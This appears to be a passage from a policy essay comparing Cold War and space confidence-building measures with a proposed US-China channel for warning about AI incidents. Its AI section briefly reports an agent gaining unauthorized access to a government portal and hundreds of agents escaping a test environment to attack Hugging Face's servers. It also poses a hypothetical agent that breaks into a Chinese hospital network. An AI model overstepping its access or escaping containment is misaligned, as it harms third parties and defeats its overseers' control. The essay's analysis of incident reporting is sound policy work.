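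One message does not establish a system for coordination. That December, SpaceX complained that a satellite from a Chinese commercial launch had passed about 200 meters from a Starlink satellite, and that as far as it knew nobody had coordinated the launch with operators of satellites already in orbit. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Warns of Near Starlink Collision With Chinese Satellites* compares this with China's 2021 complaint, when the roles were reversed. The US Commerce Department is building a civilian service to track spacecraft and help operators avoid collisions, according to Payload's *China Calls NASA On Orbital Conjunction*. A rival may find it easier to deal with a civilian office than with a military command.

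Warnings also cannot help when one side approaches deliberately. In October 2026 a Russian military satellite approached a satellite run by ICEYE US, a commercial company, in what analysts thought could be a rehearsal for an attack. There is no equivalent of INCSEA for satellites that shadow each other, although an operator watching such an approach has much the same problem as a destroyer captain watching a low-flying jet.

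### Destroying satellites on purpose

Four states have destroyed their own satellites with missiles fired from the surface or from aircraft. These tests, called direct-ascent tests, are rare but account for an outsized share of trackable debris. The table lists the tests since 2007.

| Test | Altitude | Fragments large enough to track | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 11, 2007 | About 850 km | About 3,500 | Most were still in orbit 15 years later |
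| United States, February 2008 | About 250 km | About 170 | All fell within two years |
| India, March 2019 | About 280 km | About 130 | All fell within about three years |
| Russia, November 15, 2021 | About 480 km | At least 1,500 | Most fell within a few years |

The Russian target weighed 2,180 kilograms, more than twice as much as the Chinese one, but the Chinese test has done far more lasting harm because it took place at a much higher altitude. ESA (2025) reports that re-entries of Russian fragments peaked in 2022 and have declined since.

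In the Russian test, a missile struck one of Russia's own satellites, which was orbiting only about 60 kilometers higher than the International Space Station. The station's crew of seven, two of them Russian, took shelter in their capsules in case they had to leave. Moscow denied that they had been in danger. Whatever the exact risk, Russia had its own cosmonauts take shelter, which shows that it could not control where the debris went.

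The Chinese and Russian tests were both inconsistent with guidelines that each country's own space agency had helped to write. The 2002 guidelines advised against destroying a satellite as China did at 850 kilometers, and Russia had also accepted the UN guidelines of 2007. The armed forces run these tests in both countries, and they evidently gave little weight to what their space agencies had promised other space agencies.

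### The pledge and the vote

On April 18, 2022, five months after the Russian test, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing." Canada followed in May. By late 2023, 37 states had made the same pledge, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and every member of the European Union.

On December 7, 2022, the UN General Assembly called on all states to commit, as the United States had, not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India and Pakistan were among those that abstained. Of the four states that had carried out such tests, only the United States has promised to stop.

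The promise covers tests, not possession or wartime use, and it excludes weapons that attack from orbit. It is also only a policy. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* points out that the United States has not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008, but that Congress has never written that restraint into law.

There have been no public reports of another destructive missile test since November 2021, but this is weak evidence that the pledge works. The four tests from 2007 to 2021 averaged about one every four years. At that rate, five years without a test would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

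China and Russia object that the United States gives up almost nothing under the rule. American forces destroyed a satellite in 1985 with a missile launched from a fighter and another in 2008 with a ship's missile-defense interceptor, so they know their weapons work. A state that has never hit a satellite would have to take its own on trust. The objection therefore applies much better to Iran or Pakistan than to China and Russia, which have also hit satellites. India tested in 2019 and then abstained, apparently to keep its options open after learning most of what it could from a test.

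The complaint that the rule is too narrow is stronger. At UN talks in July 2026, some states wanted a legally binding ban on destructive tests, while others said it would not restrict the development, deployment or use of anti-satellite weapons, or cover space-based weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each side has proposed the rule that constrains the other more. Since 2008 China and Russia have promoted a draft treaty against placing weapons in orbit, which would not cover the ground-launched missiles that both have tested. The American pledge would not cover weapons in orbit, and in September 2026 the US Air Force secretary disclosed that the United States has them.

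Missile defense further complicates limits on anti-satellite missiles, because an interceptor built to hit a warhead uses the same kind of rocket and guidance as one built to hit a satellite. A satellite is often the easier target because its path is predictable. A state that wants missile defenses may therefore see any limit on anti-satellite missiles as a limit on its defenses too. The essay argues that the two can be separated because tests that create debris have little military value. That seems right about the debris itself, which no military needs. It is less clear whether a hit teaches much more than a near miss, and governments that had already carried out hits are not the most convincing sources on that question.

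### The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere

The closest precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. By then fallout was turning up in milk and children's teeth around the world. Like orbital debris, fallout can harm people who had no part in the test.

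In a July 1962 test, the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometers above the Pacific, and the radiation disabled several satellites. They included Ariel 1, the first British satellite, which the United States had launched less than three months earlier.

The treaty reduced fallout, as intended. Deposits of strontium-90, one of the most worrying products of the tests, dropped steeply within a few years. They would have dropped further if France and China had also signed. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

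The treaty had much less effect on the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out roughly two-thirds of all their nuclear tests after signing, almost all of them underground. The American military chiefs had made a vigorous underground program a condition of their support. Weapons designers lost some options, such as testing the largest bombs at full power, but kept improving warheads for another three decades.

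The negotiators had also wanted to ban underground tests, but they could not agree on inspections. Washington insisted on at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, while Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Tests in the air could be detected without inspectors, because aircraft could collect the fallout outside Soviet borders. The three governments banned the tests they could detect from outside, which were also the ones that harmed bystanders. Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control would predict this result.

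China, a year away from its first bomb, denounced the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a fraud meant to preserve the signatories' nuclear monopoly. The complaint had some merit, because the United States had already tested in the atmosphere about 200 times, while the treaty would require newcomers to begin with underground tests, which are more difficult. China tested in the atmosphere anyway and exposed people downwind to fallout, a harm that made the treaty worth having even though it was unfair to latecomers.

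### When a safety rule becomes a capability limit

The 1963 treaty suggests a way to judge such cases. A ban on a dangerous kind of test is mainly a safety rule if states can still develop the weapon by a cleaner method. It becomes a limit on capability when the banned test is the only way to make the weapon work or to be confident that it will. In 1963 states could still test underground, but not their largest bombs, so the treaty did limit capability for those weapons.

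States can also test anti-satellite missiles without leaving lasting debris by firing them at ballistic missile targets. China kept testing interceptors this way after 2007, and American officials regarded at least one of these tests, in 2014, as an anti-satellite test. A state that has already hit a satellite can rely on such tests more confidently than a newcomer can, so a treaty banning tests that leave lasting debris can limit a newcomer's capability while serving as a safety rule for the more experienced state.

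A ban that also covered near misses would be very hard to verify, because a near miss looks like a missile-defense test. Few states with missile defenses would sign it. The Trump administration could hardly accept such a ban while spending $180 billion on Golden Dome, a network meant to intercept missiles partly from space.

Some technology lets states test space weapons without creating dangerous debris. In late October 2026, China tested a weapon in low Earth orbit that left no dangerous debris, according to *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). One source described the weapon as part of a system that could strike another satellite with a missile or projectile. A state can fire such a projectile in orbit without hitting anything, as the United States accused Russia of doing in 2020 (Trevithick and Altman, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese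 Space-Based Weapon Test*, 2026). Donald Trump responded to the news by saying that the United States tests weapons in space too.

The American pledge of 2022 would have allowed all of these tests. The more these weapons can replace ground-launched missiles, the less a ban on destructive missile tests limits any country's arsenal, and the easier it should be for China and Russia to accept. But the ban would then do nothing to slow the competition in orbit, where a war would produce far more debris than any test.

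## What the agreements that held had in common

INCSEA and the 1988 launch notices have outlived the Soviet Union, while the joint warning center in Moscow never opened and China never got American warhead locks. Writers have suggested several reasons for the difference. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012), a US National Defense University study, traces INCSEA to both sides' fear that an incident could escalate, the growing similarity of their surveillance operations, and their improving relations. Alberque and colleagues stress narrow scope and a danger that both sides feel. Coe and Vaynman's work points to secrecy and visibility, and Winkler credits the navies' private channel.

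Leaving aside the thaw, which is hard to separate from the agreements themselves, these suggestions and the earlier cases yield eight conditions:

- a recent scare, meaning an alarming event in the few years before the agreement
- a shared danger, which both governments think serious
- parity, meaning that the two sides are about equally capable in the activity the measure covers
- an accepted activity, meaning that neither side denies the other's right to do what the measure makes safer
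- few secrets revealed by complying
- compliance that the other side can see in ordinary operations
- a professional channel that keeps working when the governments quarrel
- narrow scope

In the table, "disputed" means that the two sides disagree or that the evidence points both ways.

| Case | Outcome | Recent scare | Shared danger | Parity | Accepted activity | Few secrets | Visible compliance | Lasting channel | Narrow scope |
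|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCSEA, 1972 | Held | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MMCA, 1998 | Long breaks, limited effect | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| US-Soviet launch notices, 1988 | Held | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint warning center, 2000 | Never opened | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
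| Early locks, Soviet Union, 1962 | Idea shared, effect unknown | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Advanced locks, China, 1990s | Never shared | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Debris guidelines, 2002 | Lasted, with uneven compliance | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-satellite test pledge, 2022 | China and Russia stayed out | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

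### The disputed entries

Three of the disputed entries concern the MMCA. American officials worry that a collision could escalate, but Redden and Saunders found that Chinese leaders and officers tended to see this risk as limited and manageable. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, but "we care about national security more." Redden and Saunders liken the close passes to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, in which one side creates a risk of accident to make the other back off.

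Parity between the two navies is hard to judge because the balance has changed. In 2012 China couldn't watch American forces around the world as the Soviet Navy had, so a rule protecting surveillance offered it little. China now has more warships than the United States, but the United States still seems to do most of the close surveillance. The MMCA's scope is disputed because its text suggests only safe practices and accident avoidance as topics, while China has used the meetings to raise much broader complaints.

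In two other cases, it is unclear whether a scare mattered. Reagan proposed launch notices in 1982, before the crises of 1983, and the two sides signed in 1988, after relations had improved. Either the alarm or the better relations could have been decisive. China asked for help with locks after the unrest of 1989, but Chinese scientists had made the same request in 1982 without any comparable alarm.

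The United States and Russia still had comparable missile forces when they agreed on the joint warning center in 2000. But Russia's military had decayed since the Soviet collapse, and the United States was pressing ahead with missile defense. The anti-satellite pledge also raises a question about parity, since it requires more of states that have never hit a satellite. States also disagree about which space weapons are acceptable.

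### Scharre and Lamberth's criteria

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, studied attempts to restrict weapons, from the medieval popes' ban on the crossbow to modern treaties on land mines. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states did, and they argue that success depends on how desirable and feasible the restriction is.

A restriction is desirable if states think the weapon's horribleness outweighs its military value. Horribleness includes the suffering a weapon causes, its danger to civilians, and its tendency to destabilize a crisis or upset the political order. The crossbow probably offended medieval rulers because a barely trained commoner could kill a knight with it. Military value usually matters more, and the popes' ban on crossbows failed because they were effective weapons. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison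 gas, but states have given up gas far more readily because it is less useful.

An agreement is more feasible when its rule draws a clear line, forces can obey it, states can check on one another, and few states have to agree. Early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and on bombing cities collapsed in wartime, partly because commanders found them impractical. Scharre and Lamberth also argue that fear of retaliation keeps states to their agreements, that new agreements often build on old ones, and that an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on its success.

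Horribleness applies poorly to safety measures because a close pass by a jet isn't an inhumane weapon, so fear of an accident takes its place. Military value applies better, but the value that matters is that of the dangerous conduct. The Soviet Navy lost little by giving up mock attacks because it could still shadow American carriers. China would lose a means of pressure if its pilots kept their distance, which explains the MMCA's weakness better than any defect in its wording.

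The ability to comply also matters for safety measures, where it often depends on whether the people who make a promise control the people who have to keep it. China's space agency accepted debris guidelines that the Chinese military then ignored. INCSEA avoided this problem because the admirals who negotiated it commanded the captains who had to follow it.

Not all the agreements that held had clear rules. Scharre and Lamberth find that simple, complete bans do better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, but INCSEA, which calls for the "greatest caution," is neither simple nor complete. Scharre and Lamberth allow that complicated rules can work between two states in peacetime, which fits INCSEA. Its annual review also gave the two navies a way to settle what the vague words meant. The regional code for encounters at sea had no such forum. Redden and Saunders note that, under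 a 2003 supplement, the symposium behind the code would not arbitrate disputes, which left each navy to judge its own conduct.

The finding about legal status fits the safety cases well, since INCSEA was never a treaty and the debris guidelines are voluntary. This casts some doubt on the proposal in a 2023 U.S. Naval Institute article to replace the ministries' accords with one between the American and Chinese governments. But the article's argument is about which Chinese bodies would feel bound, and a signature from top leaders might matter more for that than for legal force.

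Fear of retaliation helps sustain rules of conduct. By 1970, Soviet spy ships off the American coasts were as vulnerable to harassment as American ones near the Soviet Union, so each navy could retaliate in kind. Redden and Saunders consider whether the United States could put similar pressure on China by harassing its ships outside China's zone. They warn that this would require American forces to abandon the safe seamanship the United States wants China to adopt. Launch notices need no such threat, because they protect the country that sends them.

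### What the record leaves out

The failures in the table got far enough for somebody to write about them, while a proposal dropped inside a ministry may leave only a memo. Narrow scope may therefore be common among successes partly because it is common among proposals generally. For example, India has sought a hotline between its director of military operations and a Chinese counterpart since 2012, a narrow request that China has rejected.

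Unwritten restraint is also easy to miss. Scharre and Lamberth cite a tacit American and Soviet decision not to pursue anti-satellite weapons, though the example is imperfect because the United States destroyed a satellite with a missile in 1985.

The United States took part in all eight cases, so its politics and laws may account for some of the pattern. Moscow is a party to 15 of the 18 INCSEA-type agreements that Alberque and colleagues list, which may reflect Soviet and Russian diplomatic habits more than any general condition for cooperation. India and Pakistan provide a check. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged the facilities' coordinates every year since 1992, through repeated crises. The agreement is narrow and concerns a danger to both, as the theory would predict, although neither side can easily tell whether the other's list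 is complete.

An agreement may also follow from better relations without causing them. The first INCSEA talks opened in Moscow the same week the two governments announced Nixon's summit, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article on the agreement. Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, took the announcement to mean that a deal was certain, because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits."

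Incidents at sea can also fall without an agreement. Redden and Saunders report a marked drop from late 1968 through 1969, before the Soviets had agreed to talk, partly because the Americans had expressed concern. Incidents rose again in 1970, when the Soviets sent more than 200 vessels to sea for an exercise. If the two navies had signed an agreement in 1968, people would probably have credited it with the drop.

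The thaw explains why INCSEA was signed better than why it survived, since the reviews continued through the hostility of the early 1980s. An Air University review of Winkler's history concludes that navies can coordinate because of political tension as well as despite it. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation probably mattered most in 1972, but concede that the evidence is too thin to weigh it precisely against the thaw and the similarity in surveillance.

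Researchers who use nuclear history to think about AI face the same difficulties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, collects their warnings that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened without a given measure, that there was only one nuclear age, and that the surviving record may be biased. It also lists ways AI differs from nuclear technology. AI is software and hard to monitor, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced a shared view of its dangers.

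The review still finds the comparison useful, partly because learning why a nuclear measure would fail for AI is instructive. This is reasonable, but the review has a selection problem of its own. It excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so it would omit a scholar who studied the nuclear cases and found nothing to recommend.

### Which conditions seem to matter

A shared danger seems necessary for an agreement to hold. Every measure that held dealt with an accident that both governments had reason to fear. The launch agreements between India and Pakistan and between Russia and China also fit this pattern, since they mainly concern missiles that one side might see coming toward it. But a shared danger is far from enough, because most of the failures involved one too.

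Rules about how armed forces treat each other seem to hold only when each side accepts the activity that the rules cover. The table is weak evidence for this, since the MMCA is the only case that clearly lacks such acceptance. Better evidence comes from the Gulf of Aden, where American and Chinese warships worked together professionally against pirates while Chinese vessels were harassing American ships near China. The two navies and the gap between them were the same in both places, but neither country claimed the right to exclude the other from the Gulf. The comparison isn't perfect, because the ships in the Gulf had a common opponent and less reason to spy on each other.

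Territorial disputes have also interfered with China's safety agreements with the United States and Japan. When the United States tried to apply the 2014 memorandum in the South China Sea, China said the rules did not cover waters where it claims sovereignty. China and Japan agreed in 2010 to set up a hotline between their defense authorities, but the talks stopped in 2012 because of a dispute over the Senkaku Islands, and the line was not ready until 2023.

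The other conditions seem to help without being essential. A scare can get a government's attention, but states agreed on the debris guidelines without a recent one, and the United States and China did not agree on rules for air encounters until 2015, though the EP-3 collision happened in 2001. Visible compliance matters when a state could gain by cheating. It mattered much less for early Soviet warhead locks, because Moscow had its own reasons to want control over its warheads.

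A professional channel helps an agreement survive more than it helps the two sides reach one. INCSEA's annual review began only after the signing. The agreement also renews automatically every three years unless one side gives notice, so a government's anger alone doesn't end it.

The best evidence that narrow scope helps an agreement last is that the 1988 launch notices held while the broader joint warning center never opened. The center would also have revealed more and ran into the missile defense dispute, so its breadth may not be the only reason it failed. A narrow measure can fail too, as the anti-satellite pledge did with China and Russia, which object that it leaves out too much.

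It is unclear from these cases whether parity matters. The debris guidelines brought together very unequal space programs, and the United States told Moscow about its locks when it was well ahead in long-range missiles. But among the rules for encounters between armed forces, the clear success was between navies that could spy on and harass each other on similar terms. Redden and Saunders suggested in 2012 that China's attitude might change over the next 10 to 15 years as its navy grew and operated farther from home. The navy has grown, and the safety talks have kept to their schedule since 2024, but China still rejects American surveillance off its coast. This is mild evidence that inequality was not the main obstacle.

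It is also unclear how far secrecy limits cooperation. The joint warning center and the locks for China both involved sensitive information and failed. American and Russian warhead specialists also worked close to sensitive information, but their exchange lasted a decade. Trust may explain why it lasted, but so may Russia's need for help after the Soviet collapse.

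## Warning each other about AI incidents

The United States and China promised in September 2026 to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither had to stop building anything in return, so on paper the channel is an operational safety measure, like the hotline or the launch notices. Its practical effect will depend on details that the two governments haven't published and may not have settled.

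### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, urged the diplomats to follow up quickly with practical measures. Instead the talks lapsed for a time, according to Wang Zhiyuan's column *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

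Donald Trump's visit to Beijing earlier in 2026 revived the subject. China's foreign ministry announced a government dialogue on AI, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, wrote about the visit in the newsletter Logogram and think the two governments' fears were converging. In Washington, Anthropic's decision to limit access to its Mythos model seems to have led to an executive order strengthening oversight of frontier models. China's 2025 national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

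Events that summer gave both governments more to worry about. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In July, Huxiu reports, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On September 18, CNN reported a case that involved China directly. According to Huxiu's retelling, an American military analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. American aircraft were already in the air to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and called off the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware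 of the matter.

Wang notes that talks on a channel began two days after CNN's story. The story may have helped, but it can't be the source of the idea, because Karson and Koh were already describing plans for a dialogue after the Beijing summit.

Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20. Beijing had not said whether it would accept when *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the meeting the next day. Secretary of State Marco Rubio played the idea down, saying the hotline was still a concept. Yet by the end of Xi's state visit on September 25, both governments had committed to a channel.

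### Two texts and two names

Each government published its own version of what they had agreed. The American version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews quotes it next to the Chinese government's English text.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
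| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The incident channel | Agreed to establish it | Agreed to establish it |

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, while researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any person. Trump announced the new name at the United Nations on September 22, saying that "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. A week later, an executive order told federal agencies to use the name without changing the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). A channel for "SI incidents" could therefore cover existing AI systems.

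*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new name, "super intelligence" (SI). But the Chinese-language text released by Xinhua uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American term, which falls short of adopting it. The difference is harmless for now, but it could matter if the two governments try to write a joint definition of an incident, since a reader could take "SI incident" to mean only an accident with the most advanced systems.

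The American claim that the dialogue already existed has some basis. China's commerce ministry counted the September talks as the first formal AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, a count that excludes the Geneva talks.

### What November produced

Bessent told an audience in New York on November 10 that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* notes that he gave no start date for the alert channel in those remarks. As of November 17, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, neither government had said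 who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

The Shenzhen meeting did not visibly fill those gaps. Trump said afterwards that the two leaders agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but that does not cover warning each other about incidents. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an intention to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

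Five days later, the Chinese business magazine Caixin still said the next AI dialogue was due in November. Neither government appears to have published a result from that session or announced that the channel is open. The delay is not yet a bad sign, because the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened more than six months after Washington and Moscow agreed on them. The two governments may also be setting up the channel quietly, but there is no public evidence that either government could send a warning through it today.

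### What they kept out of the room

Washington kept its limits on China's access to AI chips out of the September talks. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda. The controls were still in dispute after Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "distillation" of American frontier models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop making groundless accusations. Even so, less than two weeks later the two governments were discussing incident warnings.

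Trump didn't want the September agreement to lead to much more, saying at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. That month he had dismissed fears about AI's existential risks as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. China's leaders and state-backed media had called similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a tactic to help the United States. Each government suspected that calls for restraint were a trick by the other side, so an incident channel, which required no restraint, was easier to accept.

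China has not given up its wider aims either. When a reporter asked on September 28 whether Beijing had moved toward the narrower American approach, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026).

Keeping accidents apart from competition will be harder once there is an incident to report. Suppose thieves steal the weights of an American model, the numbers that make it work, and copies spread across the internet. Karson and Koh propose that the channel cover theft by third parties, because criminals with a powerful model threaten both countries. But if American officials suspect that the thieves have ties to Beijing, a warning to China looks like an accusation or a hint about what China now has.

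### Three proposals for the channel

Ruhl, who manages the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, proposed an "AI hotline" for both civilian and military systems, based on the 1963 hotline and the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. It could be a new line or an agreement to discuss AI on the existing ones. In one of his examples, an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the American military tells the Chinese military that the system's behavior is unintended.

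Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, prefer a standing forum modeled on the MMCA, the U.S. and Chinese militaries' consultations on safety at sea. It would have a coordinating group and specialist subgroups that include people from industry. These groups would agree on definitions, exchange information regularly, set notification procedures and review incidents.

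Elmgren, cited there as Karson, also co-wrote the other IAPS proposal (Karson and Koh), so it is closer to a companion than a rival. It covers the notices themselves, which would go through a voluntary, bilateral channel run by civilians. The channel would carry only technical facts about incidents that threaten both sides.

| | AI hotline | AI Risk and Incident Dialogue | Notification channel |
|---|---|---|---|
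| Older models | 1963 hotline, 1971 accidents agreement | MMCA | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, cyber and public health arrangements |
| Main activity | Urgent calls | Regular meetings | Short factual notices |
| Military AI | Included | Existing defense channels handle physical systems | No military hosts, and no attacks clearly traced to a state |
| Main lesson from the past | A line is useless unless both sides use it | Regular meetings and narrow scope keep talks alive | Use the line routinely and keep politics out |

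Ruhl notes that the US-Chinese defense line reportedly helped in 2020, when the Chinese military feared an American attack and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reassured his counterpart. China did not answer during the 2023 balloon incident, and Ruhl takes this as a reason to put more effort into hotlines, so that both sides get used to answering. That may work if Chinese officers were unsure how to respond, but it won't help much if China stayed silent to send a message.

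He also suggests that each side could announce its major AI training runs, as the 1971 agreement required for some missile launches. That is a much bigger step than reporting accidents, because a list of training runs would be close to a progress report. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that kind of information can make a close race more dangerous.

The MMCA is an odd model for Godek and Elmgren to choose, given its long breaks and its arguments over whether American forces should be near China at all. An AI forum might do better because neither government denies the other's right to build AI, but that advantage would not come from holding regular meetings.

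China might demand concessions for taking part. Karson and Koh think it won't if both governments feel about equally threatened, since each would then lose something by withholding cooperation. This seems right, but perceptions of risk can diverge again, for example if one side has a bad accident and the other doesn't.

### Choices nobody has settled

Huxiu cites two very different counts of AI incidents. Stanford's AI Index counted 362 in 2025, about one a day. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems slipping out of control in roughly the six months to August 9, 2026, about nine a day. Some of the difference may be real growth, but much of it probably comes from different definitions. Most of the cases the Centre recorded did no substantial damage, so a channel that carried all of them would make an important warning easy to miss.

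Karson and Koh define an incident much more narrowly, as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and which endangers life or property so badly that it needs an urgent, large-scale response. This would exclude gradual problems and probably the Australian portal. The case of the Chinese cargo ship is harder to classify. An armed boarding would have endangered lives, but an analyst prevented it, so no urgent response was needed. It was still the kind of error China had most reason to want to hear about, though the United States had strong reason to keep it quiet.

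According to American press reports cited by Huxiu, the threshold for a warning would be a serious threat to national security, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Neither government has explained in its published text whether each side would judge for itself what meets that threshold. Wang thinks Beijing fears that if Washington alone writes the channel's terms, it could use the channel to put pressure on China whenever it likes.

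Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, calls for China and the United States to agree first on categories of risk, then on which events to report, how soon, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Karson and Koh instead want a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments.

A voluntary channel for reporting AI incidents is easier to start than one with penalties, but it lets a government leave out embarrassing incidents, which are the ones that matter. A penalty for not reporting works only if someone can discover the unreported incident, and outsiders often can't. At first, two rival governments could probably agree only on a few examples of what to report, without penalties.

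Karson and Koh would put the State Department in charge of the American end of the channel, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with frontier AI developers. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. The State Department already runs a round-the-clock center for nuclear notices. The American deputy director there is traditionally a military officer, but Karson and Koh would give that job to someone from CAISI. A civilian channel is useful when China suspends military contacts, but it still needs a quick way to reach the generals, who are the people most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch got no further than Russia's diplomats.

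Neither foreign ministry has led the talks so far. Bessent runs the American side from the Treasury, and the talks are part of the trade consultations. This gave them a regular schedule and ministers with authority, but a tariff dispute might now interrupt them.

The defense line usually requires 48 hours' notice, which would be far too slow for warning of an AI incident. None of the three proposals sets a deadline in hours. A government that reports quickly will know little and get some things wrong, so it would need permission to send a short first notice and correct it later. Karson and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and leave out attribution and intelligence.

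Private companies run most of the AI systems, so a warning reaches a rival state only if an engineer notices the problem, the company decides it is serious, someone calls the government, and officials decide to tell the rival. Each of them has a reason to wait, such as a lawsuit, a falling share price or the fear of giving China a propaganda victory. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote a 37-page report, which is useful for learning lessons but no help in the first hours.

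Karson and Koh admit that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they argue against waiting for it to improve. That is reasonable, because talks with China take time and domestic reporting can improve while they continue. But the channel can't be more reliable than the companies that supply its information. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on November 24, proposes that the next round of talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. Requiring developers to keep records and name an emergency contact would serve both that proposal and the warning channel.

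Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate," according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. An American company may therefore have promised to share alerts with France even though its own government has made no such promise, and the call has no provision for sending those alerts to Beijing.

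### A hospital network goes down

In a hypothetical case, an American company runs an AI agent that looks for faults in its customers' computer systems. One night the agent gets into the network of a hospital group in Chengdu, which is not a customer, and locks the staff out of patient records. Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances go to other hospitals. Chinese investigators see commands arriving from American servers.

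China would know first because the hospitals are Chinese, and the company might not notice for hours. The most useful first message would then be a question from Beijing about whether the United States recognizes the activity. That makes an incident channel more like a hotline than a launch notice, because a question needs an answer, and the officials on duty may not have permission to give one.

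Suppose the company finds the fault after five hours and stops the agent, and the US government sends a notice two hours later. The notice could list the servers involved, the hours when the agent was active, the hospital systems it changed, and the name of an engineer who can help undo the damage. Chinese technicians could check much of this themselves. If the commands stopped at the time given in the notice and the damage matches the list, the account becomes more believable. An intrusion from a server that isn't on the list would remain unexplained, just as an unannounced second missile would. The notice could also help the hospitals reopen sooner, whatever the Chinese government believes.

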